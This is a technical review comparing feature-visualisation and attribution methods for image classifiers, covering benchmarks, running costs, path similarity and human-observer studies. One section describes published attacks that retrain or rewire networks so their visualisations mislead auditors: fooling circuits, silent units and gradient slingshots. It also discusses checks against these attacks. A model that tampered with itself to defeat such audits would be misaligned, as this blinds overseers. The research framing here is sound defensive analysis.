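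The two remaining losses are a lower Faithfulness Correlation for FusionPullback on ResNet50 and a slightly worse Max Sensitivity for SoftPullback on PVT. PVT, the only transformer, has the weakest record, with 13 improvements, 4 losses and 3 unclear results in 20 comparisons. The two convolutional networks together have 33 improvements in 40.

Judging by the intervals, PullbackAscent beats GradientAscent in 14 of 15 comparisons, and the result for the other, Faithfulness Correlation on PVT, is unclear. The benchmark also included three established attribution methods, Integrated Gradients, GradientShap and DeepLift. None of them had the best average on any of the five metrics for any network.

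All these scores are for each photograph's true class. They don't cover the method's more striking use, which is moving a photograph towards a class it doesn't show.

### Ostriches without an ostrich

Satkiewicz and colleagues show photographs altered in ten steps towards "ostrich", the class Szegedy and colleagues used for their adversarial examples in 2013. The 2013 changes were invisible, but PullbackAscent adds ostrich-like features to pictures that contain no ostrich, building on shapes already there. Other examples move photographs towards "mosque", "mud turtle" and "sidewinder" in all three networks. With GradientAscent, the changes usually look like noise.

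Remarkably, ordinary networks yield such pictures without any regulariser. The method uses no generative model or collection of real photographs, so the details must come from the seed image and the network's weights.

It is harder to say whether the network relies on the features in these pictures when it classifies a photograph. Satkiewicz announced an earlier version of the work in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable*. A commenter warned that the pictures were weaker evidence than they seemed, since several heatmap methods had produced convincing illusions before. Satkiewicz replied that the paper's theoretical argument was meant to support the claim that the pictures are faithful to the network, and that five steps of basic ascent in pixel space were enough to produce sensible results specific to the image and the class. This is a good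 answer to anyone who suspects a hidden image prior, but it doesn't settle the commenter's question. A soft gate passes on weights that the network blocked for this photograph, so a picture can be faithful to the weights and still show something that played no part in the classification.

The Infidelity results are better evidence on this point than the pictures, because they test predictions about the unmodified network, though they again concern the true class. As with the iguana and the school bus, an ostrich feature in the altered picture doesn't mean that the network had detected one in the photograph. PullbackAscent has no mask or distance penalty to guard against this misreading, only the small number of steps.

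### The overlap between classes

Random Logit tests whether a method's heatmaps differ between classes, because a method that produces much the same heatmap for every class doesn't explain any of them. It computes the correlation between the heatmap for the true class and the heatmap for a randomly chosen other class, and values near zero are better. The test is especially relevant here because SoftPullback modifies the backward pass, and Leon Sixt and colleagues used the test to examine why many earlier methods of that kind fail. On ResNet50, PullbackAscent scores 0.21 and GradientAscent scores 0.002.

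Satkiewicz and colleagues reply that the metric should be interpreted cautiously when a method changes the image step by step. Different classes share features, and PullbackAscent can reshape the same parts of a photograph towards either of two classes, so a higher correlation may partly reflect these shared features.

That is plausible, but they were less cautious in an earlier version, where they discussed Guided Grad-CAM, an older heatmap method that also modifies the backward pass, and cited its high Random Logit score as evidence that its heatmaps hardly depend on the target. One could test this explanation by choosing the other class deliberately. If shared features explain the overlap, it should be large for two breeds of dog and small for a dog and a lorry.

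However, GradientAscent's near-perfect score on Random Logit means little, because a method can score very well without explaining anything. Two patterns of pure noise in an image of this size would typically have a correlation of about 0.003. GradientAscent's result also changes almost completely when the photograph changes imperceptibly, so we would expect it to change for a different class too.

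The averages are also deceptive. SoftPullback's score on ResNet50 is 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.42. If each photograph contributed a value between 0 and 1, an average of 0.06 would limit the standard deviation to 0.24. The published score is in fact the absolute value of an average of signed correlations, in which strong positive and negative overlaps cancel. Combining the average with the standard deviation gives the typical size of the overlap, whatever its sign:

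| Method on ResNet50 | Published score | Standard deviation | Typical size of the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| SoftPullback | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| GradientAscent | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| PullbackAscent | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

By this measure, PullbackAscent's results for two classes overlap less than SoftPullback's, although its published score is more than three times as high. A strong negative correlation means that the heatmaps contain the same pattern with light and dark reversed, so it is little evidence that each class has its own picture. PullbackAscent's overlaps are mostly positive and moderate, so much of each picture could still be specific to its class, but finding what is specific to "terrapin" requires comparing its picture with one made for another class.

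### An unregularised baseline and untested units

GradientAscent is a good baseline for testing whether the direction matters, because everything else stays the same. It is a weak baseline for judging the pictures PullbackAscent makes, because unregularised gradient steps were already known to produce noise. Satkiewicz and colleagues discuss Feature Accentuation, and praised its image quality in an earlier version of the paper, but did not include it in the benchmark. Their results therefore show that PullbackAscent gets visible changes with far fewer steps and no image prior, but not which of the two methods gives clearer or more faithful pictures.

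They also judged the pictures by eye, without a panel of viewers like those who compared DVCE and DiG-IN, and they did not measure how realistic the altered photographs look.

The choice of networks may make the method look somewhat better than it is. In an earlier version of the paper, Satkiewicz and colleagues wrote that they had preferred PVT to the more common ViT partly because PVT divides the image more finely and so gives better heatmaps. They also found it harder, though still possible, to get pictures of similar quality from a newer set of ResNet50 weights. They suspect that newer training methods change the distribution of inputs to the ReLUs, in which case one value of τ would not suit every network.

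Every test used a class score as the target. The formulas also apply to a channel or a single neuron, because the backward pass can start from any direction in any layer, but Satkiewicz and colleagues leave hidden units to future work. A unit in the middle of a network has fewer layers of gates between it and the pixels, so softening may change its picture less. Steps of length 20 may also not suit a neuron that depends on only a small patch of the photograph. If that patch is 50 pixels wide, the step changes 7,500 values instead of 150,528, and each changes about four and a half times as much.

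## One step or many: what is gained and what it costs

PullbackAscent alters a photograph in five steps and processes the whole photograph at each step. Feature Accentuation takes 100 steps and processes 16 crops at each. Nearly all of the computation is forward and backward passes through the network, so counting passes gives a first comparison that doesn't depend on the computer.

### Counting the passes

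The counts below are calculations from the published settings.

| Method | Steps | Copies of the image per step | Forward and backward passes | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftPullback | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| PullbackAscent | 5 | 1 | 5 | none |
| Feature Accentuation | 100 | 16 | 1,600 | 1,600 partial forward passes |
| DiG-IN | 20 | 16 | 320 | 800 passes through Stable Diffusion, forwards and backwards |

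The partial passes in *Feature Accentuation* come from the distance penalty. This penalty requires the network to also process the matching crops of the original photograph, up to the penalty layer. The program can't do this once and store the results, because it draws new crops at every step.

Feature Accentuation therefore needs 320 times as many full passes as PullbackAscent. The difference in running time can be smaller, because a graphics card can process the 16 crops of one step together, although the steps themselves must run one after another. If 16 crops took no longer than a single image, Feature Accentuation would take 20 times as long, since it uses 20 times as many steps.

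Most of DiG-IN's computation happens outside the network under study. DiG-IN generates a new image in every round of the search, using 20 denoising steps. Stable Diffusion runs twice per step, once with the text and once without it, so 20 rounds take 800 passes. The intermediate results of a whole round don't fit in the graphics card's memory, so the program discards most of them and recomputes them during the backward pass. Augustin and colleagues mention the amount of computation as a drawback and suggest switching to a faster diffusion model that needs only one to eight steps. Using four steps would reduce the 800 passes to 160.

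### Running times

Satkiewicz and colleagues timed their methods on batches of ten images, using an Nvidia RTX 4050 with 6 GB of memory, a graphics card of the kind found in laptops. These are the times in seconds for all ten images:

| Method | ResNet50 | PVT | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.074 |
| SoftPullback | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.130 |
| GradientAscent | 0.270 | 0.289 | 0.334 |
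| PullbackAscent | 0.419 | 0.349 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.632 | 2.802 | 3.349 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.448 | 13.308 | 13.754 |

The last two rows show that a plain heatmap can take longer than an altered photograph. SmoothGrad computes a separate gradient for every noisy copy of the photograph. Integrated Gradients fades the photograph in from a baseline such as a black image, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. On ResNet50, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients took about 41 and 148 times as long as a single gradient, respectively. DeepLift, another established method, took 0.222 seconds, about half as long as PullbackAscent.

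Soft gates also add computing time. SoftPullback took 37% longer than the gradient on PVT, 52% longer on ResNet50 and 76% longer on VGG11. Satkiewicz and colleagues call the overhead modest, which is fair compared with the time needed to average over noisy copies.

Hamblin and colleagues ran Feature Accentuation on two GeForce RTX 2080 cards but report no running time, and Augustin and colleagues report none for DiG-IN. Feature Accentuation's time can be roughly estimated from the laptop figures. GradientAscent made 50 forward and backward passes on ResNet50 in 0.27 seconds, or 5.4 milliseconds per pass. At that rate, 1,600 passes would take about nine seconds, and the partial passes would add a little more. PullbackAscent took 0.042 seconds per image, so an accentuation on the same card would take roughly 200 times as long.

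Visualisations that start from noise are also slow. *VITAL* reports 23 to 28 seconds for one MACO picture and about 40 seconds for one of its own class pictures, including the time to compute the reference images' statistics. Pictures of inner units take two to three minutes and require relevance scores, which need an extra backward pass.

These times aren't directly comparable with the laptop figures, because *VITAL* doesn't name the hardware and the output is different. Each picture describes a unit in general, so it can be made once and reused for every photograph. At 40 seconds each, pictures of all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 11 hours. An accentuation or a pullback has to be computed again for every combination of photograph and unit.

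### What the extra steps change

Satkiewicz and colleagues varied the number of PullbackAscent steps, K, and kept the step length at 20. The table shows Infidelity, the error in predicting how damage to the image changes the score, and Focus, the share of the heatmap that lies on the right tiles of a mosaic. Lower Infidelity and higher Focus are better.

| K | Infidelity, ResNet50 | Infidelity, PVT | Infidelity, VGG11 | Focus, ResNet50 | Focus, PVT | Focus, VGG11 |
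|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 15.9 | 0.746 | 0.617 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 0.757 | 0.591 | 0.637 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 0.750 | 0.574 | 0.638 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 0.726 | 0.554 | 0.623 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 0.674 | 0.537 | 0.606 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few steps. On PVT, adding a second step achieves about three quarters of the improvement in Infidelity between one step and five, and on VGG11 about two thirds. ResNet50 gains hardly anything after the second step. Going from five steps to ten roughly doubles the computation and improves little.

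Very small differences in the table are not meaningful. With K = 1, the heatmap is the SoftPullback multiplied by a constant, which shouldn't affect Infidelity. Yet on VGG11, K = 1 scored 15.9 and SoftPullback, tested separately, scored 16.3, presumably because the metric perturbs the image at random.

Focus, by contrast, peaks at two or three steps on the convolutional networks and declines from the start on PVT. On all three networks, it is lower after ten steps than after one. This is probably because the ascent starts to reshape the other tiles of the mosaic towards the target class, just as it can create ostrich features in a photograph without an ostrich.

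More steps also make the heatmaps of the convolutional networks less stable. Max Sensitivity measures the largest relative change in the heatmap after an imperceptible change to the photograph. With ten steps instead of one, it rises from 0.12 to 0.36 on ResNet50 and from 0.21 to 0.52 on VGG11. A small difference in the first step slightly changes the image used in the second, and this carries through to later steps. On PVT, Max Sensitivity falls from 1.11 to 0.80, so the heatmaps are more stable, but the result is still poor.

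Taking more steps lets the program recompute the direction, but it also moves the image further. The tests of step length help to separate these effects. Five steps of length 5 move the image by at most 25, hardly further than a single step of length 20, but their Infidelity is 6.3 on VGG11 and 2.0 on PVT, compared with 15.9 and 6.2 for the single step. That is more than 90% of the improvement from five full-length steps. Recomputing the direction therefore matters much more for this metric than how far the image moves.

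Shorter steps also improve Focus. On ResNet50 it is 0.773 with five steps of length 5, 0.726 at the usual length of 20 and 0.688 at length 40. Five short steps seem better for someone who only wants a heatmap.

They would make a poor picture, though, because with the usual ImageNet preprocessing a total change of 25 alters each colour value on average by at most about four of 255 brightness levels, which is difficult to see. Satkiewicz and colleagues describe their defaults as a compromise between staying close to the photograph, making the features clear and scoring well. They used ten steps for the ostrich pictures, which are the most striking, but that setting gives a Focus of only 0.674 on ResNet50, below the best score.

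We can't apply these results to the 100 steps of Feature Accentuation, where λ limits the change and the optimiser needs enough steps to balance the unit's response against the penalty. Both large experiments in *Feature Accentuation* used 100 steps, so we can't tell from them whether fewer would have been enough. Using 25 steps with four crops each would be worth testing, and would take 100 passes, or about half a second on the laptop card.

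### Set-up costs

On a new network, the user first has to find the sensitive region for λ. Trying the two extreme values and six in between takes eight accentuations, or 12,800 passes, which is a little over a minute by the estimate above. Choosing the final λ within the region probably takes longer than this search, because someone has to look at the pictures.

PullbackAscent needs no such search, but it needs special rules for the backward pass. Convolutions and fully connected layers can keep the ordinary rule. ReLUs use soft gates, layer normalisation keeps its scaling factors fixed, and attention keeps its attention weights fixed. Max-pooling layers divide the signal among several positions.

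Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small window. The ordinary backward pass sends the whole signal to the position of that number, even if another was almost as large. SoftPullback gives position i the share

p_i = e^(z_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j/τ)

where z_i is the number at that position and τ is normally 0.3. For a window with the values 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the shares are 55%, 39%, 4% and 2%. The second position, which would ordinarily get nothing, now gets more than a third of the signal.

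A short piece of code can change the backward pass without changing the network's output. Suppose b is the number that the layer should output and a is a softer version of it. The program computes

y = a − stop(a) + stop(b)

where "stop" tells the backward pass to treat a number as a constant. The two a's cancel in the forward pass, leaving b, while the backward pass only sees the first a.

Satkiewicz and colleagues automatically replace the layers of a pretrained network that need special rules and leave the others unchanged. For PVT, they also had to rewrite the attention layer so that its internal scores were accessible. A user with a different transformer may have to do the same and then check that the modified network gives the same outputs as the original. Feature Accentuation works with the ordinary backward pass, so it doesn't need these changes.

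The values of τ can also need tuning. Lowering it to 0.01 for max pooling in VGG11 improved PullbackAscent's Infidelity from 5.6 to 4.1, but raised Max Sensitivity from 0.39 to 0.77. Using one τ for every ReLU assumes that their inputs are on a standard scale, which batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel's values, helps to ensure. The original VGG11 lacks batch normalisation, unlike the tested version, so the usual τ of 0.6 may not suit the original.

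Methods that use outside data have other requirements. VITAL normally uses 50 real images of a class but still works with fewer. According to *VITAL*, CLIP recognised the intended class in 57.6% of the pictures made with five reference images and 66.6% of those made with 50. Using 100 brought no further improvement. For an inner unit, the user must first cut a large image collection into patches and find those that activate the unit most.

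DiG-IN needs little tuning, since Augustin and colleagues used the same settings for all their counterfactuals and classifiers. But it has to caption every photograph, search for settings that reproduce it, and segment it.

### Choosing a method for a question

Speed is a weak reason to prefer one method over another for a single photograph, because nine seconds is a short wait, but it becomes important with large collections. On the laptop card, the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would take about eight minutes with SoftPullback, 35 minutes with PullbackAscent and five days with Feature Accentuation.

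SoftPullback therefore suits searching many photographs, for example to find those where a class score depends heavily on the background. But shapes such as a wheel or a beak can be hard to make out in its heatmap, and PullbackAscent quickly shows what the network's weights would add to the photograph.

Feature Accentuation is the better-supported choice for hidden units, because Hamblin and colleagues applied it to channels and single neurons, whereas all the published tests of PullbackAscent concern class scores. It also offers more control, since the user can set how closely an early layer's response to the new image must match its response to the photograph. For a large collection, it makes sense to use SoftPullback to find the few puzzling photographs and then take the extra seconds to accentuate those.

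Neither method is ideal for every question. Someone who wants to see a realistic version of the scene in which the network calls the dog a cat needs a counterfactual from a method like DiG-IN. One VITAL picture may be more useful than a hundred accentuations for learning what a unit responds to across all photographs.

### The missing comparison

Neither *Feature Accentuation* nor the paper by Satkiewicz and colleagues compares the two methods directly. Hamblin and colleagues, who published first, compared accentuations with natural images and with visualisations that start from noise. Satkiewicz and colleagues compared PullbackAscent with GradientAscent and several attribution methods. VGG11 is the only network that both groups studied.

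Running both methods on the same photographs would show which gives better results, but not why, because they differ in several ways at once. An experiment with four combinations would be more informative:

| | Ordinary gradient | SoftPullback |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | GradientAscent | PullbackAscent |
| Frequency weights, crops and penalty | Feature Accentuation | Untested in either paper |

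The untested combination should need little new code, since the modified layers could replace the ordinary ones inside the network that Faccent optimises. But if the penalty's gradient also went through soft gates, a step meant to bring the image back towards the photograph might not do so. Computing that gradient with the unmodified network could avoid this.

The two methods should also change the photograph by the same amount, because a method that alters it more will usually show more. One could record the distance from the photograph after each step of PullbackAscent, then look for the λ that gives an accentuation at the same distance. Pixel distance ignores patterns, so the comparison is worth repeating with distances measured in an early layer.

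Equal computing budgets are harder to arrange, because with 1,600 steps and no penalty, PullbackAscent would probably move the image far from the photograph. It would be better to keep five steps and average each direction over 320 noisy or cropped copies, which also makes 1,600 passes. Feature Accentuation could run with progressively fewer steps and crops until its pictures became noticeably worse.

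The targets should include the true class, the wrong answer for a misclassified photograph, and a class whose score the photograph lowers, like "school bus" for the iguana. They should also include channels and single neurons. Both methods should be tuned with the same effort on a separate set of photographs.

Infidelity alone would be a questionable way to choose between a pullback and an accentuation. It treats the change to the photograph as a prediction of how the score reacts to damage, which is close to what a pullback represents. An accentuation is meant for a viewer, and its frequency weights are designed to favour broad shapes. A more neutral test would cover the regions of the original photograph that each method changed most, and compare the fall in the unit's response with the fall from covering equally large regions elsewhere. People who don't know which method made a picture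 could also judge how clearly it shows the feature.

Such an experiment is feasible on the laptop card, where 1,000 accentuations would take about two and a half hours by the estimate above. Measuring stability would take longer, since it requires a new accentuation for every slightly changed photograph. The program would also have to reuse the same random crops, or the measured instability would include differences caused by the crops.

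If PullbackAscent did as well as Feature Accentuation at the same distance, the crops and the penalty would be unnecessary for that kind of target. If the untested combination did clearly better than both, soft gates and regularisation would address different problems, and using them together would make sense.

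## Whether the network processes the altered images like natural ones

A clear picture reveals little about how a network handles photographs if the network processes the picture differently. For example, a unit might activate strongly through channels that hardly matter for photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raised this objection to visualisations that start from noise. They built networks whose visualisations are plainly false, then looked for a milder version of the problem in an ordinary network.

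### A circuit that shows the wrong picture

Take the class score for "feather" in InceptionV1 and call its value F. Geirhos and colleagues wanted a new unit, A, that responds to photographs exactly as F does but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. They combined F with D, the value of an existing unit that responds to doughnuts, and with E, the output of a small extra classifier. E is 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

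B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F + kE − k)
A = B + C

Suppose k is 100 and an image gives D = 3 and F = 20. If E is 1, then B is 0 and C is 20, so A equals F. If E is 0, then B is 3 and C is 0, so A equals D. A search that starts from noise therefore maximises the doughnut unit throughout, while every photograph still gets its correct feather score.

This only works if E classifies images correctly throughout the search, not just at the end. Geirhos and colleagues trained E to distinguish ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs from 472,500 images taken at various stages of visualisation runs. It classified 99.49% of new images correctly. The task is fairly easy because the images in a search start as noise and never come to resemble photographs.

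They then gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, so that each displayed the visualisation of the unit 100 places away. The network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit display the Mona Lisa by storing the picture in the weights of one very large filter.

Another of their methods needs no classifier. Visualisations usually excite a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added a term to the unit's output that stays at zero until the response exceeds the natural range. They call the added parts silent units. With these in one ResNet50 layer, the visualisations of all 512 channels looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

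A company might use such tricks to hide something from an auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues think this may rarely be plausible. They mainly wanted to prove that a unit's visualisation can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

### Path similarity in an ordinary network

To find out whether something similar happens without tampering, they measured how similarly the network processes two images at each layer. They listed all the activations each image produces in a layer and computed Spearman's correlation between the two lists, which compares the order of the values rather than their size. This measure is called path similarity.

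The raw correlations vary a lot between layers, so they need reference points. Let S_same be the average for two photographs of the same class, S_diff the average for photographs of different classes, and S_vis the average for a photograph and a visualisation of the same class. The normalised score is

(S_vis − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff)

If the three averages were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, the score would be 0.2. A score of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of something else do.

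Comparing everything in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so Geirhos and colleagues used ten random classes, ten visualisations for each, and a sample of the possible pairs. The visualisations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of InceptionV1, and the score rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

The low scores might only mean that visualisations are unusual images. To check, the researchers repeated the baselines with NINCO, a collection of photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, activations were still much more similar between two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing than between a visualisation and a photograph of its class. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the low scores, although visualisations may simply be stranger than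 any photograph.

The evidence comes from class scores in a single network. Passing the test would also prove less than failing it, because an image that the network processes like a natural one can still mislead viewers about what a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass because all the cows in the training data stood on it. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

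### What their theorems rule out

Geirhos and colleagues also studied how much any visualisation of this kind can reveal in principle. Suppose the search works perfectly and finds the images with the lowest and highest possible responses, along with those two values. If someone predicts that the response to a new image will be halfway between the two values, the error is never more than half the range. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting the response from the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error.

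The proof uses very simple functions of an image with one pixel, whose value x runs from 0 to 1. One unit's response stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. Another's climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays there. A search could return the same lowest and highest points for both units, but at x = 0.5 their responses are 0 and 1. Someone who sees only those points can't tell whether the response at x = 0.5 is nearer its minimum or its maximum, and any prediction they make will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units.

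This worst-case result shows that a misleading unit is always possible, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training often produces one. In some experiments, people predict responses from visualisations better than chance, which is compatible with the theorems. The argument also applies to explanations that show the photographs with the highest responses, so it isn't a reason to prefer them to visualisations.

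An accentuation supports a more modest claim, about one photograph and the images near it. If a network's response can change by at most L per unit of distance, then its response to any image within distance d of the photograph is within Ld of its response to the photograph. This bound would be a meaningful guarantee if L were small, and Geirhos and colleagues find that a small enough L weakens their negative result. But an ordinary network's response can change a great deal over a tiny distance, which is why adversarial examples exist. Starting from a photograph therefore makes the question easier but doesn't guarantee that the response stays close to the original.

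Some evidence suggests that simpler units are easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues started the search from strongly activating photographs for 84 units of InceptionV1 and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps tended to score higher in an earlier study of how well people understood them (a correlation of −0.36 between angle and score). The scores had no measurable relation to how far the whole route strayed from a straight line. They call this preliminary, but it is mildly encouraging for methods that take only a few steps.

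### The "super-natural" scores of accentuations

*Feature Accentuation* directly answers the path-similarity problem, using the 1,751 photographs accentuated towards their own classes at five values of λ. For every layer of InceptionV1, Hamblin and colleagues computed the average correlation between an accentuation and the natural photographs of its class. They left out the photograph the accentuation started from, because that correlation would be trivially high. They used Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves.

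On average, the accentuations correlated more strongly with the natural photographs of their class than those photographs did with one another. Hamblin and colleagues call such images "super-natural".

The result depends on λ. Without a penalty, the accentuations behaved less like natural images and more like visualisations that start from noise, so starting from a photograph is not enough by itself to make the network process the result like a natural image. A strong penalty gave excellent scores in the early layers but worse ones in later layers. Intermediate values gave the best overall results.

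It sounds odd that an altered photograph could be more natural than a real one, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a pattern m, which the whole class shares, and a pattern e, which belongs to that photograph alone. Suppose also that the patterns are uncorrelated and that e has three times the variance of m. Two photographs of the class then have a correlation of 0.25. Here is what happens when someone changes the proportions:

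| Activations of the altered image | Correlation with other photographs of the class | Correlation with the seed image |
|---|---|---|
| m + e (no change) | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2m + e | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 2m + e/2 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| m alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row has the best class score because it has lost everything specific to the photograph, which also makes it the worst of the four as an explanation of that photograph. A super-natural score could therefore mean either that the accentuation has strengthened what the network detected in this bird or that it has replaced much of this bird with a typical one.

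The λ curves suggest some replacement. As λ rises, so does the correlation with the seed image, but similarity to the class peaks at a moderate λ. The setting that makes an image most typical therefore doesn't keep it closest to its own original path. Hamblin and colleagues acknowledge that an accentuation can score well by using pathways found in other images of the class. They don't treat this as a serious problem, but it matters a good deal for the stated aim of explaining one particular photograph.

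The method's design also makes high scores more likely in the early and last layers. The penalty in mixed3a keeps early activations close to those of a real photograph. Raising a class score pushes the last layers towards activations typical of that class, and even the visualisations from noise improved there. The middle layers are the most informative part of the test because neither term of the objective acts on them directly.

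A method that starts from a natural image can also easily match natural images on path similarity, since the unaltered photograph does so by definition. An adversarial change too small to see might match them too, because it would probably barely affect the early layers' activations and could make the late layers' activations more typical of the class. Path similarity can show that a search has drifted away from natural images, but not whether a viewer can learn anything from the resulting picture.

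These results are still an improvement on visualisations from noise, and they answer the objection in its original form. But they don't cover the cases where accentuation would be most useful. All 1,751 photographs were correctly classified and moved towards the right class, so the test included no misclassified images, such as a barber shop that the network took for a truck, and no channels or single neurons. Satkiewicz and colleagues' benchmark didn't measure path similarity for PullbackAscent.

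A more direct test would compare what causes the response to the photograph with what causes the response to its accentuation. For each image, one could compute how much each activation in an earlier layer contributes to the target, as Hamblin, Saha and colleagues did when they separated excitation from inhibition. If the same activations drove the target in both images, the accentuation would have exaggerated the original response. Otherwise, it would show another way to excite the unit, however typical it looked.

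### Randomising the weights

Hamblin and colleagues used the junco photograph to test whether the picture depends on what the network has learned, which path similarity cannot show. They randomised more and more layers until the penalty dominated and the picture stopped changing.

The order of randomisation may explain this. In the original version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues randomise the layers from the class scores back towards the pixels. An early penalty layer would keep its trained weights until near the end, so the penalty for moving away from the photograph would stay the same until then. Meanwhile, more and more of the layers that produce the class score would be random. If the score became less sensitive to changes in the image, the penalty at the same λ would eventually outweigh any possible gain in the score.

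The beginning of the test is therefore the informative part. The pictures still changed there, but no longer towards the intended birds, which is good evidence that accentuations depend on the trained weights in the later layers.

### Manipulated networks and a natural starting image

A circuit with an extra classifier is easy to spot if an auditor knows what the architecture should look like. More recent attacks leave the architecture intact and change only the weights. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues retrained existing networks so that a search from the usual starting noise leads to a picture of the attacker's choice (*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, 2024). In a ResNet50, the visualisation for "wolf spider" came to resemble a Dalmatian, while accuracy fell by one percentage point. The attack also worked on MACO visualisations of a vision transformer.

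Bareeva and colleagues suggest checking the photographs that excite the unit most, which still mostly showed the original subject after their attack. This check can fail, because the attack in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) changed both the synthetic pictures and which photographs excited the unit most. That attack may be easier to notice from its effect on accuracy, which dropped from 76% to 69% at best when Bareeva and colleagues tried it on the same ResNet50.

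The attack that Bareeva and colleagues describe probably wouldn't work on accentuation, though nobody seems to have tried it. The attack assumes that the attacker knows roughly where the search will start, and all the searches they report start from noise. Accentuation starts from a photograph, which lies far from that region, and the retraining is meant to preserve the network's activations on real images.

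But starting from a natural image does not always prevent manipulated visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues repeated their silent-unit experiment with a randomly chosen photograph as the starting image, and the units in the manipulated layer again produced nearly identical pictures. They describe no distance penalty, so their method was closer to plain activation maximisation than to Feature Accentuation.

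With silent units, the added term is zero at the photograph, and the search at first follows the unit's true gradient. The search goes wrong only after the response rises above the natural range. A penalty or a small number of steps could stop it before then. The user can check this by comparing the final response with the highest response to any photograph in a large collection. If the final response is lower, this kind of added term has probably had no effect.

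An attacker who expected this check could lower the threshold. Geirhos and colleagues did this with an adversarially trained ResNet50, letting the added term act on the top 1% of natural responses. Accuracy fell from 63.92% to 63.78%, which few people would notice. Geirhos and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to compete as they have over adversarial examples.

The fooling circuit would be harder to adapt to accentuation. It has to treat the seed image as natural or the network's accuracy would suffer, so the search starts by optimising the genuine unit. The attacker would have to train the classifier to recognise accentuations soon after they begin to differ from the photograph, when they still look almost the same. A strong distance penalty makes this more difficult by keeping the whole search close to the original.

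An attacker can manipulate even the first step from a photograph, which matters for SoftPullback and PullbackAscent. Suppose an attacker adds a function h to a unit's response f, where h is zero for every natural image but rises steeply once an image stops looking natural. The network would give the same answers to all photographs, but its gradient at each of them would be ∇f + ∇h instead of ∇f. Geirhos and colleagues point out that other researchers had already altered networks to produce misleading heatmaps without changing their ordinary behaviour. A pullback differs from a gradient, so such an attack might need changes to work on it, but a pullback depends on the same weights.

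For someone studying a standard network from a trusted source, deliberate manipulation is a minor worry, and drift from the seed image's own path through the network is more serious. An auditor has to consider both. Bareeva and colleagues have released their code, so a useful next experiment would be to run Feature Accentuation and PullbackAscent on their altered ResNet50, starting from photographs of wolf spiders, and see whether any Dalmatian spots appear.

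## Tests with human observers and with recordings from the visual cortex

A viewer may learn nothing from an altered photograph, even if a network processes it normally. Researchers have tested visualisations by asking people to predict what a unit will respond to. Neuroscientists have also used accentuation to alter photographs with the aim of driving real neurons, then recorded the neurons' activity to check whether they responded as intended.

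### Photographs as a rival explanation

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first experiments of this kind on units inside a network, using channels of InceptionV1. In the main experiment, participants saw a set of images that strongly excite a channel and a set that produce very low activations. They then chose which of two new photographs would also strongly excite the channel. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method.

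Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and in 92% with photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Only ten people took part, but a second experiment with 23 people replicated the result and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. With a single strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

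This task may favour photographs. The new photographs came from the extremes of the channel's responses, so a participant could often succeed by matching the general subject without knowing which detail mattered. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, a participant shown photographs of whole dogs can still pick out another dog.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which the detail matters. They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the channel more. Synthetic images should help with this task if, as Olah and colleagues argue, optimisation separates what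 causes a response from what merely accompanies it.

The online experiment had 50 participants in each of five groups. Those without reference images were right 60% of the time, and those with synthetic images about 67%. But the other three groups, who saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, also scored 66% to 67%. Always choosing the copy with less of the main object covered would have scored 63%, so participants with reference images did only about four percentage points better than this rule. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the participants' scores.

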